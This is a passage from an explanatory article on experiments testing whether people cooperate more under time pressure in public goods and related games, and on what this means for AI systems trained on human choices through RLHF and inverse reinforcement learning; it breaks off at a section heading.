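# Fast and slow cooperative choices as training data for AI

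## The games, the two kinds of thinking, and how AI learns from human choices

In psychology and economics, cooperation means giving up something of one's own so that others gain more in total. Researchers have tested whether people cooperate more when they must answer within seconds than when they must stop and think, mostly by having strangers play short games for money. Interest grew after *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012) reported that people who decided fast gave more, a result that later teams have disputed. The question also matters to AI developers, who train systems on human choices and judgments, because any effect of speed on what people choose would also affect what the systems learn.

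Suppose a hypothetical player in such a game puts her money into a common pot that benefits the whole group when the experimenter gives her ten seconds to decide, but keeps it when the experimenter makes her wait and think. An AI system learning her values from only the quick choice would have evidence that she will give up money for strangers, while a system with only the slow choice would have evidence that she won't. In the standard experiments, each person plays under only one condition, so the results compare the averages of two groups and don't show whether any one person would change her mind.

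### The games

Most of the experiments use the public goods game. In *Registered Replication Report* (2017), Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues repeated one of the 2012 experiments in 21 laboratories. In their version, four people each receive $4 and decide how much to put into a common project. The experimenter doubles the total and splits it evenly among the four. If everyone contributes everything, each leaves with $8. If three contribute everything and the fourth keeps her $4, the $12 pot becomes $24, each person gets $6, and the fourth leaves with $10.

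A dollar in the pot becomes two dollars for the group. The giver gets 50 cents back, so she loses 50 cents while the other three gain 50 cents each, whatever anyone else does. The game is also "one-shot", meaning the players decide once, anonymously, and nobody can reward or punish anyone afterwards. That removes most of the ordinary selfish reasons for being generous.

Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, gives the general form. With n players, player i earns

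e − c_i + m(c_1 + … + c_n)

where e is the starting money, c_i is the player's own contribution, and m is what each unit in the pot pays back to every member. The game is a dilemma only if m lies between 1/n and 1. Below 1/n the group as a whole would lose by contributing, and above 1 even a selfish player would contribute. With four players and a doubled pot, m is 0.5.

The prisoner's dilemma presents the same conflict as a yes-or-no choice for each of two players. In its simplest version, each can pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. Both do better if both pay than if neither does, but each does best by paying nothing while the other pays.

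In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money with another, who has no say. Giving normally doesn't increase the total, so researchers usually class it as altruism rather than cooperation. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests a split, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. The proposer may therefore make a generous offer just to avoid rejection, so the offer is poor evidence of how much they care about others.

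### Intuition and deliberation

Intuition is fast, automatic thinking that takes little effort. Deliberation is slower, takes effort, and can override a first response. A well-known puzzle shows the difference. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Ten cents comes to mind at once, but checking shows that the bat alone would then cost $1.10, so the ball must cost five cents. Psychologists call theories built on this contrast dual-process theories, and many call the two kinds of thinking System 1 and System 2, or Type 1 and Type 2.

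Intuitive processes are usually fast, but speed does not define them. Capraro treats speed and effort as "typical correlates" of the two types of thinking and warns against using them as definitions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites work by Keren and Schul on how these features don't always occur together in experiments. A process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic.

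De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, objects to the common assumption that each kind of thinking produces responses that the other could not. In some newer models that Capraro describes, two competing responses arise automatically, and people then deliberate to settle the conflict. If something like this is true of the public goods game, giving and keeping could both be intuitive, and the question "is cooperation intuitive?" would be badly posed.

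Players don't always use extra time to override an impulse. According to *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning*, deliberation has at least four functions: controlling a response, generating one, justifying one, and regulation. A player who waits ten seconds might spend them finding reasons for what she already meant to do. Early experiments with Wason's selection task, a logic puzzle about testing a rule, give some support to this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recounts that people often explained their answers with invented reasons, when an automatic process had driven their choices.

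Experimenters cannot see which kind of processing a player is using, so they try to push players towards one or the other. They have four main ways of doing this.

- **Time limits.** Bouwmeester and colleagues told some players to decide in less than ten seconds, with a countdown on the screen, and told others to think for at least ten seconds first. An experimenter can enforce a delay by hiding the button that submits the answer, but cannot make anyone answer in time. Capraro adds that players may already have thought the matter over while reading the instructions, and that limits of five to ten seconds may be too long to isolate a first reaction.
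- **Cognitive load.** Players hold a string of digits in memory while they decide, or listen to a series of letters and press a button whenever a letter matches the one two places back. The task occupies working memory, which deliberation needs. Load can only weaken deliberation; it offers no way to strengthen it.
- **Depletion.** Players first do something that demands self-control, on the theory that they will have less of it left for the game. This is probably the shakiest method of the four, because some meta-analyses that correct for publication bias find that the depletion effect may be zero.
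- **Instructions to trust feeling or reason.** The experimenter asks players to rely on emotion or on reason, or has them write about a time when gut reactions, or careful thought, served them well. The drawback is that players may then do whatever they think an "emotional" or a "rational" person is supposed to do.

It is far from clear that all four move people in the same direction. The title of *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma game* states its result. In *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, depletion also lowered cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, though only among players new to such experiments. Both findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that intuition favours giving. But load and depletion might do something other than switch people to intuition, and it is hard to tell from the choices alone which explanation is right.

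Alternatively, the same person can answer twice, once under pressure and once at leisure. This comes closer to the invented player above. But people like to appear consistent, so they may stick to their first answer.

### How AI systems learn from people

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it further towards the behaviour they want. One standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these picks by giving each answer a score. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Developers used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT, an early and influential example of RLHF, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

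The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry model. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. To fit the model, developers look for the scores that make the recorded picks most probable, which means minimising the average penalty, −log P(chosen over rejected). The penalty is about 0.13 when the answer the rater chose leads by two points, and about 2.13 when the rejected answer leads by two.

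*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the formula as a binary logit model, a standard tool for analysing choices between two options, so it can be fitted to the choices of players in a game as easily as to those of AI raters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of hurried players contribute and 45% of delayed players do. The formula then scores "contribute" 0.41 points above "keep" for the hurried players and 0.20 points below it for the delayed players. Pooling equal numbers from each group puts "contribute" 0.10 points ahead, a figure that describes neither group. Because the formula has no term for decision time, the proportion of hurried players in the data determines which option scores higher, without anyone having decided which should.

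Similarly, according to the same survey, pooling comparisons from raters who differ from one another does not recover a neutral "human preference", because the score depends partly on how the developers sampled the raters.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that raters' choices are judgments made under instructions and time pressure, and should not be confused with ground truth. RLHF also assumes that a rater has a preference between the two answers and that the task captures it. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) consider neither assumption safe, partly because time pressure encourages snap judgments.

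Inverse reinforcement learning starts from actions instead of comparisons. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward and the system finds behaviour that produces it. A thermostat given a point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F will learn to switch the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. An inverse reinforcement learning system would observe the heater going on and off and infer that the target is 70°F.

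The public goods game shows how this might work for a person. Capraro describes a simple way to represent how much people care about others, in which a player's satisfaction is

w_s × (own money) + w_o × (others' money)

Contributing a dollar costs the player 50 cents and brings the other three $1.50 between them. This is worth it to her only if 1.5 × w_o is greater than 0.5 × w_s, that is, if she values a dollar for them at more than a third of a dollar for herself. An observer would therefore infer a weight above one third if she contributes and below one third if she keeps the money. For the invented player, an observer would draw incompatible conclusions from the two records. The inference also depends on assumptions, such as that the player understands the rules. A hurried player who misread them and thought that contributing would earn her more would look generous.

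Developers have applied the same idea to language models. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) derived a reward from expert demonstrations alone by training a small classifier to distinguish the experts' answers from the model's own, using a short list of features. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reviews language model alignment from this angle, including building reward models from human data.

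Developers can also write down what they want. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and compares answers using a list of plain-language principles, which replaces much of the work of individual raters. People still have to choose the principles, and Ghafouri and colleagues include constitutional AI among the methods that treat human judgments as ground truth.

Newer training methods add large amounts of practice on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems. This helps little with cooperation, because a program can't check whether a player ought to have contributed. For that, developers still have to rely on what people do or say.

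### Fast or slow, done or said

The invented player's case and others like it involve two distinctions. One is whether the person answered quickly or slowly. The other is whether she did something with real consequences or only stated what is right or preferable. Describing these cases as a conflict between fast choices and slow judgments combines the two distinctions, but each can vary without the other, which gives four kinds of data.

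| | Done | Said |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | Money put into the common pot within a ten-second limit | A verdict on a moral dilemma under a time limit, or a rater's snap pick between two AI answers |
| **Slow** | Money put into the common pot after an enforced wait | A verdict on the same dilemma after an enforced wait, or a written principle that people have drafted and revised |

Both of the invented player's records belong in the left-hand column because they are things she did. A rater's pick belongs in the right-hand column, even if it takes two seconds, because the rater gives up nothing by making it.

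Spiliopoulos and Ortmann (2017), in *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, distinguish time limits imposed by an experimenter from response times that people choose. Much of the behaviour that digital platforms learn from is presumably fast in the second sense. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) links algorithms that learn from behaviour to people's fast, automatic rules of thumb. However, Spiliopoulos and Ortmann warn against treating a freely chosen fast response as evidence of intuition. A person may answer quickly because the choice is easy, and the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary, explains quick answers without a separate intuitive system.

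Most research varies only one of the two distinctions. The public goods experiments compare fast and slow choices that people actually make. A separate literature compares fast and slow statements about what people would do or approve of, usually in dilemmas about killing one person to save several. *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making* is a recent example. Results across this literature are mixed. *Thinking About Reasons for One’s Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* cites some experiments in which time pressure made people less willing to endorse the killing, some in which it made them more willing, and some in which it made no difference.

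*Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) is unusual in having data for all four cells. More than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States judged four such dilemmas and played four dictator games in which they could keep money or give it to charity. Some worked under time pressure and others under an enforced delay, while a separate experiment compared cognitive load with no load. Neither time pressure nor load changed the judgments or the giving. The study still cannot compare doing with saying, because the dilemmas were about killing and the games were about charity.

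A full test would ask people both how much they will contribute and how much someone in their place should contribute, each under a short time limit and after an enforced wait. Without that, a gap between fast choices and slow judgments is hard to interpret. Suppose 50% of hurried players contribute, while 80% of people who have had time to reflect say that one should. Reflection might account for the whole gap. But 80% of hurried people might also have said that one should contribute, in which case the gap would come entirely from saying so costing nothing.

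## Why fast choices might be more cooperative: the theories

People have most of their important dealings with the same people repeatedly. Someone who covers a colleague's shift can expect the colleague to return the favour, and someone who refuses may get no help later. So cooperating usually benefits even a selfish person in the long run. David Rand and his co-workers based the social heuristics (rules of thumb) hypothesis on this observation. They propose that people make a habit of behaviour that usually benefits them, then carry the habit into one-shot laboratory games, where cooperating costs them money.

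A player with ten seconds to decide acts on the habit. With longer, she may notice that the game is anonymous and happens only once, and keep her money. Rand, Brescoll and colleagues (2016), in *Social Heuristics and Social Roles*, therefore predict that deliberation in a one-shot game can make a generous player selfish but not the reverse, because however long a selfish player thinks, she won't find a way to benefit from giving.

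### Bear and Rand's model

Adam Bear and Rand modeled the hypothesis mathematically in *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation* (2016). In their model, members of a population meet in pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma. A player who cooperates gives up c so that the partner gains b, and a player who defects gives up nothing. With probability p the two keep playing indefinitely, and otherwise they play once and never meet again.

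Mosleh and Rand (2018), in *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation*, use b = 4 and c = 1. In their repeated game, a player either always defects or plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move. A defector can exploit a tit-for-tat player only once, and averaged over endless rounds the gain from that is zero. The payoffs per round are:

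| Player's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, one-shot game | 3 | −1 |
| Defect, one-shot game | 4 | 0 |
| Cooperate, repeated game | 3 | 0 |
| Defect, repeated game | 0 | 0 |

In the one-shot game, defecting earns more whatever the partner does. In the repeated game, cooperating earns more if the partner cooperates too.

A player who acts on intuition can't tell which game she is in, so she does the same thing in both. Deliberating tells her, but it has a cost, such as the time she could have spent on something else. The cost varies from one meeting to the next, because people are sometimes busy and sometimes not. Bear and Rand drew it at random from between 0 and a maximum d, with every value equally likely. Each player has a threshold T, the most she will pay to deliberate. Strategies that earn more spread through the population, and only two ever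 win:

- Intuitive defectors always defect and never deliberate.
- Dual-process cooperators cooperate by habit, but deliberate when it is cheap enough, and defect if the game turns out to be one-shot.

To see how much a dual-process cooperator should pay to deliberate, consider what she gets for it. If the game is repeated, she was going to cooperate anyway, so she has gained nothing. If it is one-shot, she switches to defecting and saves c, whatever her partner does (4 instead of 3, or 0 instead of −1). One-shot games come up with probability 1 − p, so on average deliberating is worth

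T = c(1 − p)

and she should do it only when it costs less than that. With c = 1 and p = 0.6, the threshold is 0.4. If costs run from 0 to 1, she deliberates in 40% of her meetings, which means that she defects in 40% of one-shot games and cooperates in the other 60%. At p = 0.9 the threshold is 0.1, and she cooperates in 90% of one-shot games. The rarer such games are in her life, the less it is worth checking for them.

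In this model, a ten-second limit makes deliberating harder, and an enforced wait makes it easier. The model therefore predicts that hurried players will cooperate more.

The habit must also earn a player more than defecting would. Against a cooperative partner, a player who cooperates without thinking earns b − c more than a defector in a repeated game and c less in a one-shot game. She earns more on average if p(b − c) > (1 − p)c, which simplifies to p > c/b, or one quarter with the numbers above. This shows only that the habit can survive once everybody has it. *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* (Bear, Kagan and Rand, 2017) applies the stricter test of whether a strategy earns more than its rival in a population split evenly between the two. Dual-process cooperators pass this test once p reaches about 0.3.

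The model also explains why people who defect by habit don't learn to deliberate. Such a player gains from deliberating only if the game is repeated and her partner has deliberated too, since otherwise the partner defects and both get nothing. If p = 0.2 and her partner deliberates half the time, deliberating is worth 0.2 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.3 to her. With the costs of deliberating spread evenly between 0 and 1, she therefore does it in 30% of meetings. Her partner's best reply to 30% is 18%, her best reply to that is about 11%, and so on until neither deliberates.

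### Changing the assumptions

Yale Scientific reported that Kristian Myrseth and Conny Wollbrant, who study economic behaviour, criticised the model's claim about what evolution never favours. Jagau and van Veelen (2017), in *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation*, traced that result to the assumption that every cost of deliberating is equally likely. With other distributions, "dual-process defectors", who defect by habit and deliberate in order to cooperate when they will meet the partner again, can also evolve. An abstract by Jagau in Tinbergen Institute's *PhD Lunch Seminars Amsterdam* (2016) points to hump-shaped distributions, such as the normal distribution, in which most costs lie near the middle.

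An invented example shows why the shape of the cost distribution matters. In it, p is still 0.2 and the average cost is still about 0.5, but nine in ten costs lie between 0.4 and 0.5 and the rest lie close to 1. If a player's partner deliberates nine times in ten, deliberating is worth 0.2 × 3 × 0.9 = 0.54 to her. That is more than the usual cost but less than the costs near 1, so she also deliberates nine times in ten, and neither player would gain by deliberating less.

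So evolutionary theory alone does not establish that fast responses should be cooperative. Whether they should be depends on how the time and effort needed for thinking vary in real life, which nobody has measured in these terms. But the generalisation matters less for the experiments than it may seem to, because a dual-process defector who deliberates in a one-shot game still defects. Under the strategies described so far, deliberation never makes a player more generous towards a stranger they will not meet again.

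Bear and colleagues relaxed two other assumptions. One was that deliberation never makes mistakes. Suppose a player who deliberates misidentifies the game one time in ten. She will then sometimes defect on a partner she is going to meet again, which lowers her payoff by 3. With p = 0.6, the most she should give up to deliberate falls from 0.4 to about 0.18, and once p reaches 0.75 she should never deliberate. The benefit b now matters too. When b is larger, she loses more by wrongly defecting, so she deliberates less and cooperates more often in one-shot games.

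Bear and colleagues also let intuition pick up cues about the game. If the cues are good enough and repeated games are not too common, a "dual-process attender" can do best. Her first response is to cooperate when the situation looks like the start of a lasting relationship and to defect when it doesn't. Deliberation corrects both mistaken cooperation and mistaken defection. For instance, someone who snubs a newcomer because of his accent might realise on reflection that they will be working together for years. Anonymous online games offer few cues, so Bear and colleagues expect people there to rely mostly on habits that don't distinguish between situations.

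Mosleh and Rand changed the model so that players deal with only a few neighbours, which means cooperators tend to meet other cooperators. The cooperative habit then spreads at lower values of p, and players deliberate less.

### Rival theories

*Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality* mentions an alternative, that people are selfish by impulse and cooperate only through active self-control. Isler, Gächter and colleagues (2021) call this the self-control account in *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*. On this account, a player is tempted to keep the money, but on reflection she wants to do her share as long as others do theirs, even at a cost to herself. This preference is known as strong reciprocity. The account reverses the social heuristics hypothesis, in which people have cooperative intuitions and selfish preferences,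 so it predicts that players will give more after a delay.

Isler and colleagues suspected that people would be most tempted when cooperating means not taking something. They compared two games with equivalent payoffs. In the giving game, each of four players could put up to 10 tokens into a common pot. In the taking game, the pot already held 40 tokens and each player could take out up to 10. The effects were small, but players of the taking game who had a five-second limit left less in the pot than those who had to wait, as the self-control account predicts. Average contributions in the giving game did not change.

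The same data pose a more serious problem for Bear and Rand's model. A self-interested player who deliberates in a one-shot game should contribute nothing, yet players who had to wait contributed about 6.5 of their 10 tokens on average. Many may have misunderstood the game, since only 44% of those in the giving game could say which choice would earn them the most, and Bear and colleagues allow for this kind of confusion. But across both games, players who did know still contributed about 6.1 tokens. The spillover of habit might explain a small difference between fast and slow players, but it can't easily explain most of the cooperation, which Isler and colleagues attribute mainly to strong reciprocity.

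Nativists agree that the first response is often cooperative, but they hold that people are born with the tendency rather than learning it. Bear and colleagues cite one such argument, by Delton and co-workers, which compares the losses from two mistakes. With b = 4 and c = 1, a person who wrongly treats a lasting relationship as a single meeting forfeits 3, while one who makes the opposite mistake loses 1. Natural selection could therefore favour people who cooperate even when the odds are two to one that they will never see the other person again. Bear and Rand's model uses the same arithmetic, and Mosleh and Rand note that the spread of strategies in such models can represent either genetic evolution or people imitating one another. The mathematics therefore can't show whether the habit is inherited or learned.

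Capraro has changed his mind about what explains fast choices. In the 2019 version of his review, he extended the social heuristics hypothesis to all one-shot games. He proposed that people acting on intuition play a Nash equilibrium of the game's everyday counterpart, which may be repeated or have different stakes. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. When people deliberate, in his account, they play an equilibrium of the game they are actually in.

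By 2024, Capraro had replaced this with a theory of self-preservation, in which intuition follows three rules: avoid being harmed, avoid harming others (especially if that puts oneself at risk), and avoid ending up with less than others. These rules have no obvious implication for the public goods game. If one of four players puts in her $4 and nobody else contributes, she leaves with $2 and the others with $6 each, so two of the rules favor keeping her money. But if she thinks of free-riding as harming the group, and half expects to be punished for it, the remaining rule favors contributing. To predict her choice, the theory needs to explain which danger comes to mind first.

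### Where the predictions differ

If cooperation is a learned habit, people should be able to unlearn it. Somebody who has played dozens of one-shot games for money has had many chances to learn that giving doesn't pay. According to the social heuristics hypothesis, her fast choices should become more selfish, and time pressure should affect her less than it affects a newcomer. Nativists would expect practice to matter less and the tendency to cooperate to appear early in life, which is one reason to study children. The self-control account makes no clear prediction, since practice might weaken the temptation or strengthen the excuse for giving in to it. On the self-preservation account, the effect of experience depends on whether it has convinced the player that nobody retaliates.

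Comparing trusting and distrustful people is a sharper test of these theories. In Bear and Rand's model, p is a feature of the world people live in, so someone who grew up among people who cheat, or where few dealings last, should have learned to defect by habit. She will defect in a one-shot game whether or not she has time to think. The social heuristics hypothesis therefore predicts that trusting and distrustful people differ in their fast choices and become more alike when they have time to think. The self-control account suggests the reverse, because a strong reciprocator wants to cooperate only if she expects others to, so trust should matter most once she has had time to act on what she wants. Self-preservation gives roughly the same prediction as the social heuristics hypothesis, because a distrustful player's first thought will be that others will exploit her. A nativist would expect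 a person's own surroundings to matter less, though an inborn tendency could still adjust to them.

Dictator games are a harder case for the social heuristics hypothesis. Two people who take turns cooperating can both come out ahead because cooperation creates a gain, but if one gives the other $5 and gets $5 back next week, both end up where they started. Rand and colleagues conclude that intuition should not favour giving in these games on a narrow reading of the hypothesis. On a broader reading, intuition might favour giving if people who look selfish lose out in their other relationships.

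They argue that this happens to women more than to men. People expect women to be unselfish, and women who aren't are less likely to be hired, promoted or helped. Women also more often have roles, such as mother or nurse, that involve caring for others every day. Acting on intuition should therefore make women, but not men, give more in a dictator game. The 22 experiments that Rand and colleagues pooled showed this pattern. The hypothesis implies no such difference in games of cooperation, since repeated cooperation benefits both sexes. According to *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, any gender difference in cooperation is probably very small.

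Rand and colleagues also made a less obvious prediction. A woman who describes herself in traditionally masculine terms, as dominant or independent, still lives among people who treat her as a woman. Her habits should therefore be as generous as other women's, and only her deliberate choices should be more selfish. For women who describe themselves as warm or tender, and for men of either description, deliberation should make little difference. They found this pattern too, using data from three of the 22 experiments. It is better evidence for learned habits than the overall gender difference is, because a simple inborn difference between the sexes would not predict it. But the broad reading is flexible. If men had been the fast givers, researchers could easily have explained that too, by proposing a reputation that men need to protect.

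The self-control account predicts that both men and women will give more in dictator games after thinking, and it gives no reason to expect a difference between them. The self-preservation account gives little reason to expect fast giving, because the recipient can't retaliate and the dictator starts with more. It could still fit the result for women, because looking selfish is riskier for them.

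### What a fast contribution is evidence of

In the previous section, an observer saw an invented player contribute and inferred that she valued a dollar for the others at more than a third of a dollar for herself. The same observer would be badly wrong about a dual-process cooperator. She cares only about her own earnings, so the correct weight on the others' money is zero, but she contributes whenever she is too busy to deliberate. Her slow choice reveals what she wants. Her fast choice reflects the dealings she is used to or, if the tendency is inborn, the conditions in which her ancestors lived. An inborn tendency might still work through real concern for other people, since such concern can evolve because it benefits those who feel it, even if they aren't seeking that benefit. A later section takes up the philosophical question of whether a habit with such origins counts as one of her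 values.

On the self-control account, a player who contributes within seconds has had little chance to restrain any temptation to keep the money. Either her commitment to doing her share is unusually strong or the money didn't tempt her, so an observer learns something about her moral character. He would also need to know what she expected the others to do, because a strong reciprocator who expects everyone else to keep their money will keep hers. He learns much less from a player who keeps her money under time pressure, since she might have contributed after a minute's thought.

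If Capraro is right, people who contribute quickly may be doing so to avoid other people's anger, and an AI system that took their choices as a sign of generosity would be mistaken. This could be tested by assuring players that nobody can find out what they chose or retaliate. A player who contributes out of caution should then stop, even with only seconds to decide, while one acting from habit should continue unless she has learned to recognise anonymity quickly.

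## Experiments that impose time limits, and the dispute over replication

In two of the ten experiments in their 2012 paper, Rand, Greene and Nowak randomly assigned players of a one-shot public goods game either to decide within ten seconds or to wait at least ten seconds before deciding. The players in one experiment were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and those in the other were college students in a laboratory.

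About half of the players under time pressure answered too late. Rand and his co-authors excluded them and the few delayed players who answered too early, then compared the rest. In the laboratory, players who met the deadline gave about 61 cents more of their $4 (15.3 percentage points) than players who waited. The online experiment found a difference in the same direction.

Tinghög, Andersson and Bonn (2013), in *Intuition and cooperation reconsidered*, criticized the decision to leave out the late players. Their five experiments, with about 2,500 people in three countries, did not confirm the 2012 result, which they attributed to the exclusion of half of the hurried group. Rand, Greene and Nowak (2013), in *Rand et al. reply*, answered that the effect held up in a reanalysis of the kind their critics had suggested and also appeared in a pool of 15 studies covering 6,910 decisions.

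The reanalysis supported the original finding only when the two experiments were combined. Bouwmeester and colleagues recount that, with the players who missed the time limit included again, neither experiment shows a statistically significant difference on its own. In the laboratory experiment, the gap falls from 15.3 points to 8.6 (49.4% against 40.8%), with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 19. That interval is compatible with both no effect of time pressure and a very large one.

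### How leaving out late players can create an effect

Suppose that 100 people play under a ten-second limit and another 100 play after an enforced wait. In each group, half the people are quick deciders who give 70% of their money, and half are slow deciders who give 50%. Suppose also that the limit doesn't change how much anyone gives, and that the slow deciders miss the deadline. The average contribution is then 60% in both groups.

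If the analysis excludes everyone who broke the time rule, the hurried group loses its 50 slow deciders, and its average rises to 70%. The delayed group loses nobody, because quick deciders can wait ten seconds as easily as slow ones, so its average stays at 60%. The exclusions therefore create an apparent ten-point effect of time pressure, even though time pressure changed no one's choice.

More generally, if a share q of the hurried players meet the deadline, and they give F on average while the late ones give S, the false effect is

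(1 − q)(F − S)

In the example, this is 0.5 × 20, or 10 points. If 90% of players met the deadline, it would be 2 points. The problem grows with the share of players who miss the deadline, and it disappears if quick and slow deciders are equally generous.

In the public goods game they probably aren't. Bouwmeester and colleagues cite evidence that people who decide quickly of their own accord tend to give more, a pattern the next section examines. One possible reason is that a player who means to give everything doesn't have to decide how much to hold back. In a game where keeping the money is more appealing, the bias could be in the opposite direction.

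The usual remedy is the intention-to-treat estimate, which compares everyone assigned to each condition, whether or not they complied. Because participants are assigned at random, the two groups should contain about the same mix of quick and slow deciders. However, this estimate measures the effect of telling people to hurry, which may be weaker than the effect of hurrying. If everybody ignored the instruction, the estimate would be zero even if real time pressure had a large effect.

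The same problem affects any data set made up only of quick answers. A system trained on choices made within ten seconds would learn mainly from people who decide quickly. If those people were generous, the developer couldn't tell whether speed had made them generous.

### The 21-laboratory replication

Bouwmeester and Verkoeijen designed a larger test of the 2012 laboratory experiment, with extensive advice from Rand. Twenty-one laboratories in 12 countries each registered their plans before collecting data, and together they tested 3,596 people aged 18 to 34. Sessions normally had at least 12 participants, so that people would believe the other players were real but couldn't work out who in the room was in their group. At Rand's suggestion, the researchers added on-screen timers, which the original experiment lacked.

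Although they could see a countdown, 65.9% of the players under time pressure missed the deadline, while only 7.5% of those in the delay condition answered too soon. Whether hurried players appeared to give more therefore depended almost entirely on how the researchers treated the players who answered late.

| Players included | Number of players | Hurried minus delayed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
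| Everyone | 3,596 | −0.37 |
| Only those new to such games | 2,000 | −2.19 |
| Only those who understood the rules | 2,304 | −0.64 |
| Only those who kept to the time rule | 2,276 | 10.37 |
| Only those who met all three conditions | 792 | 12.34 |

The estimate for all participants has a confidence interval of −2.6 to 1.9 points, so a large effect of the instruction in either direction is unlikely. Estimates from individual laboratories ranged from about −9 to 8 points, but chance alone would produce about that much spread, so there is no sign of a real effect in some countries but not others.

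In the Copenhagen laboratory's data, excluding players who broke the time rule reverses the apparent effect of time pressure. Before exclusions, the 107 hurried players gave 53.5% on average and the 109 delayed players gave 61.0%, so the hurried players gave 7.5 points less. Among those who kept to the time rule, the 42 hurried players gave 73.3% and the 100 delayed players gave 60.0%, so the hurried players gave 13.3 points more. These averages imply that the 65 hurried players who answered too late gave only about 41%.

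If the ten-point gap among compliant players across all the laboratories were a real effect, time pressure must also have made the late players about six points less generous, because the overall difference was near zero. Bouwmeester and colleagues point out that a defender of the social heuristics hypothesis would then need to explain why an instruction to hurry made some people deliberate more than those told to stop and think. They consider selection the simpler explanation, and it is hard to disagree. By the formula above, a difference of about 16 points between the punctual and the late players would produce the whole gap.

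The instruction made people decide faster, including many who missed the deadline. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, decisions took an average of 11 to 16 seconds under time pressure and 22 to 34 seconds under the delay. The exception was the Indian laboratory, where both groups averaged over 40 seconds. It therefore seems unlikely that the near-zero result arose simply because players ignored the clock.

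The result doesn't rule out a moderate effect of deciding in under ten seconds. About 34% of the hurried players and 7.5% of the delayed ones decided that fast, so the instruction moved only about 27% of people across the ten-second cutoff. If it affected giving only in this way, the effect on those people would be the overall difference divided by 0.27, or about −1.4 points, with a range from roughly −10 to 7. The assumption is doubtful, since people who took 12 seconds instead of 28 had also hurried, but the calculation shows how much the missed deadlines reduced precision.

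### Compliance, comprehension and experience

Rand has defended the original approach. According to *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, 2020), he argued in 2017 that leaving out late players gives a better picture of what time pressure does. He considered this safe because meeting the deadline was unrelated to the characteristics that researchers had measured. He has also argued that so many experiments find no effect because players often miss the deadline and understand the rules poorly.

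Kvarven and colleagues reanalysed data from a 2014 paper by Rand and his co-workers and found that players who met the deadline differed from those who missed it. They add that finding no difference would not have settled the matter, because people may also differ in ways that nobody measured. This seems right, since the problem in the worked example comes from how quickly a person naturally decides, which age or gender might not reveal. Rand seems to have changed his position on this point. According to Kvarven and colleagues, he included non-compliant players in his updated analysis, *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation* (2019).

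The second argument is more serious, because low compliance can hide an effect. If that were the main reason for the null results, experiments with higher compliance should show larger effects. Kvarven and colleagues tested this and found only a small, statistically insignificant positive relationship, both across all methods and among time-pressure experiments alone.

Isler and colleagues ran a better test in the first of their two studies, using a financial incentive to get nearly everyone to respect the time rule. Of the players with a ten-second limit, 93.6% met it, and 88.9% of the delayed players waited as instructed. The hurried players took 6.2 seconds on average and the delayed players took 28.2. Yet the hurried players contributed an average of 6.31 out of 10 tokens and the delayed players 6.43, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With almost 1,400 people in the comparison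 and so few late answers, neither selection nor disobedience can easily account for this result.

Tinghög and colleagues had also largely solved the problem in 2013 by mentioning the time pressure in the instructions. Rand objected that this might affect how well people understood the game, presumably because people may read differently when they know a countdown is coming. He left such experiments out of his 2016 meta-analysis. Kvarven and colleagues included them, arguing that time pressure can interfere with understanding no matter when the experimenter announces it.

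If many players misunderstand the game, an experiment could miss a real effect of deliberation. A player who wrongly believes that contributing will earn her the most money has no selfish reason to stop contributing, however long she thinks. But in the 21-laboratory replication, the difference between the groups stayed near zero among the 2,304 players who answered the comprehension questions correctly. This check is imperfect because players answered the questions after making their choice. If time pressure affected their answers, excluding players who answered incorrectly could unbalance the groups, just as excluding late players could.

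Time pressure might also confuse people, so what looks like fast generosity may be partly a mistake. The economists Goeschl and Lohse tested this and found that time pressure did not directly make players more likely to be confused, but its effect on their contributions depended on whether they were already confused. After accounting for this, the economists concluded that deliberation, rather than intuition, drove cooperation.

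Rand has also suggested that people who often take part in such experiments may have unlearned the habit of cooperating, which would hide the effect. The replication team anticipated this and encouraged laboratories to recruit early in the semester and seek students who had seldom taken part in psychology studies. Among the 2,000 players who said they had never done anything like the game before, the hurried players gave 2.2 points less than the delayed ones, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

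### A five-second limit

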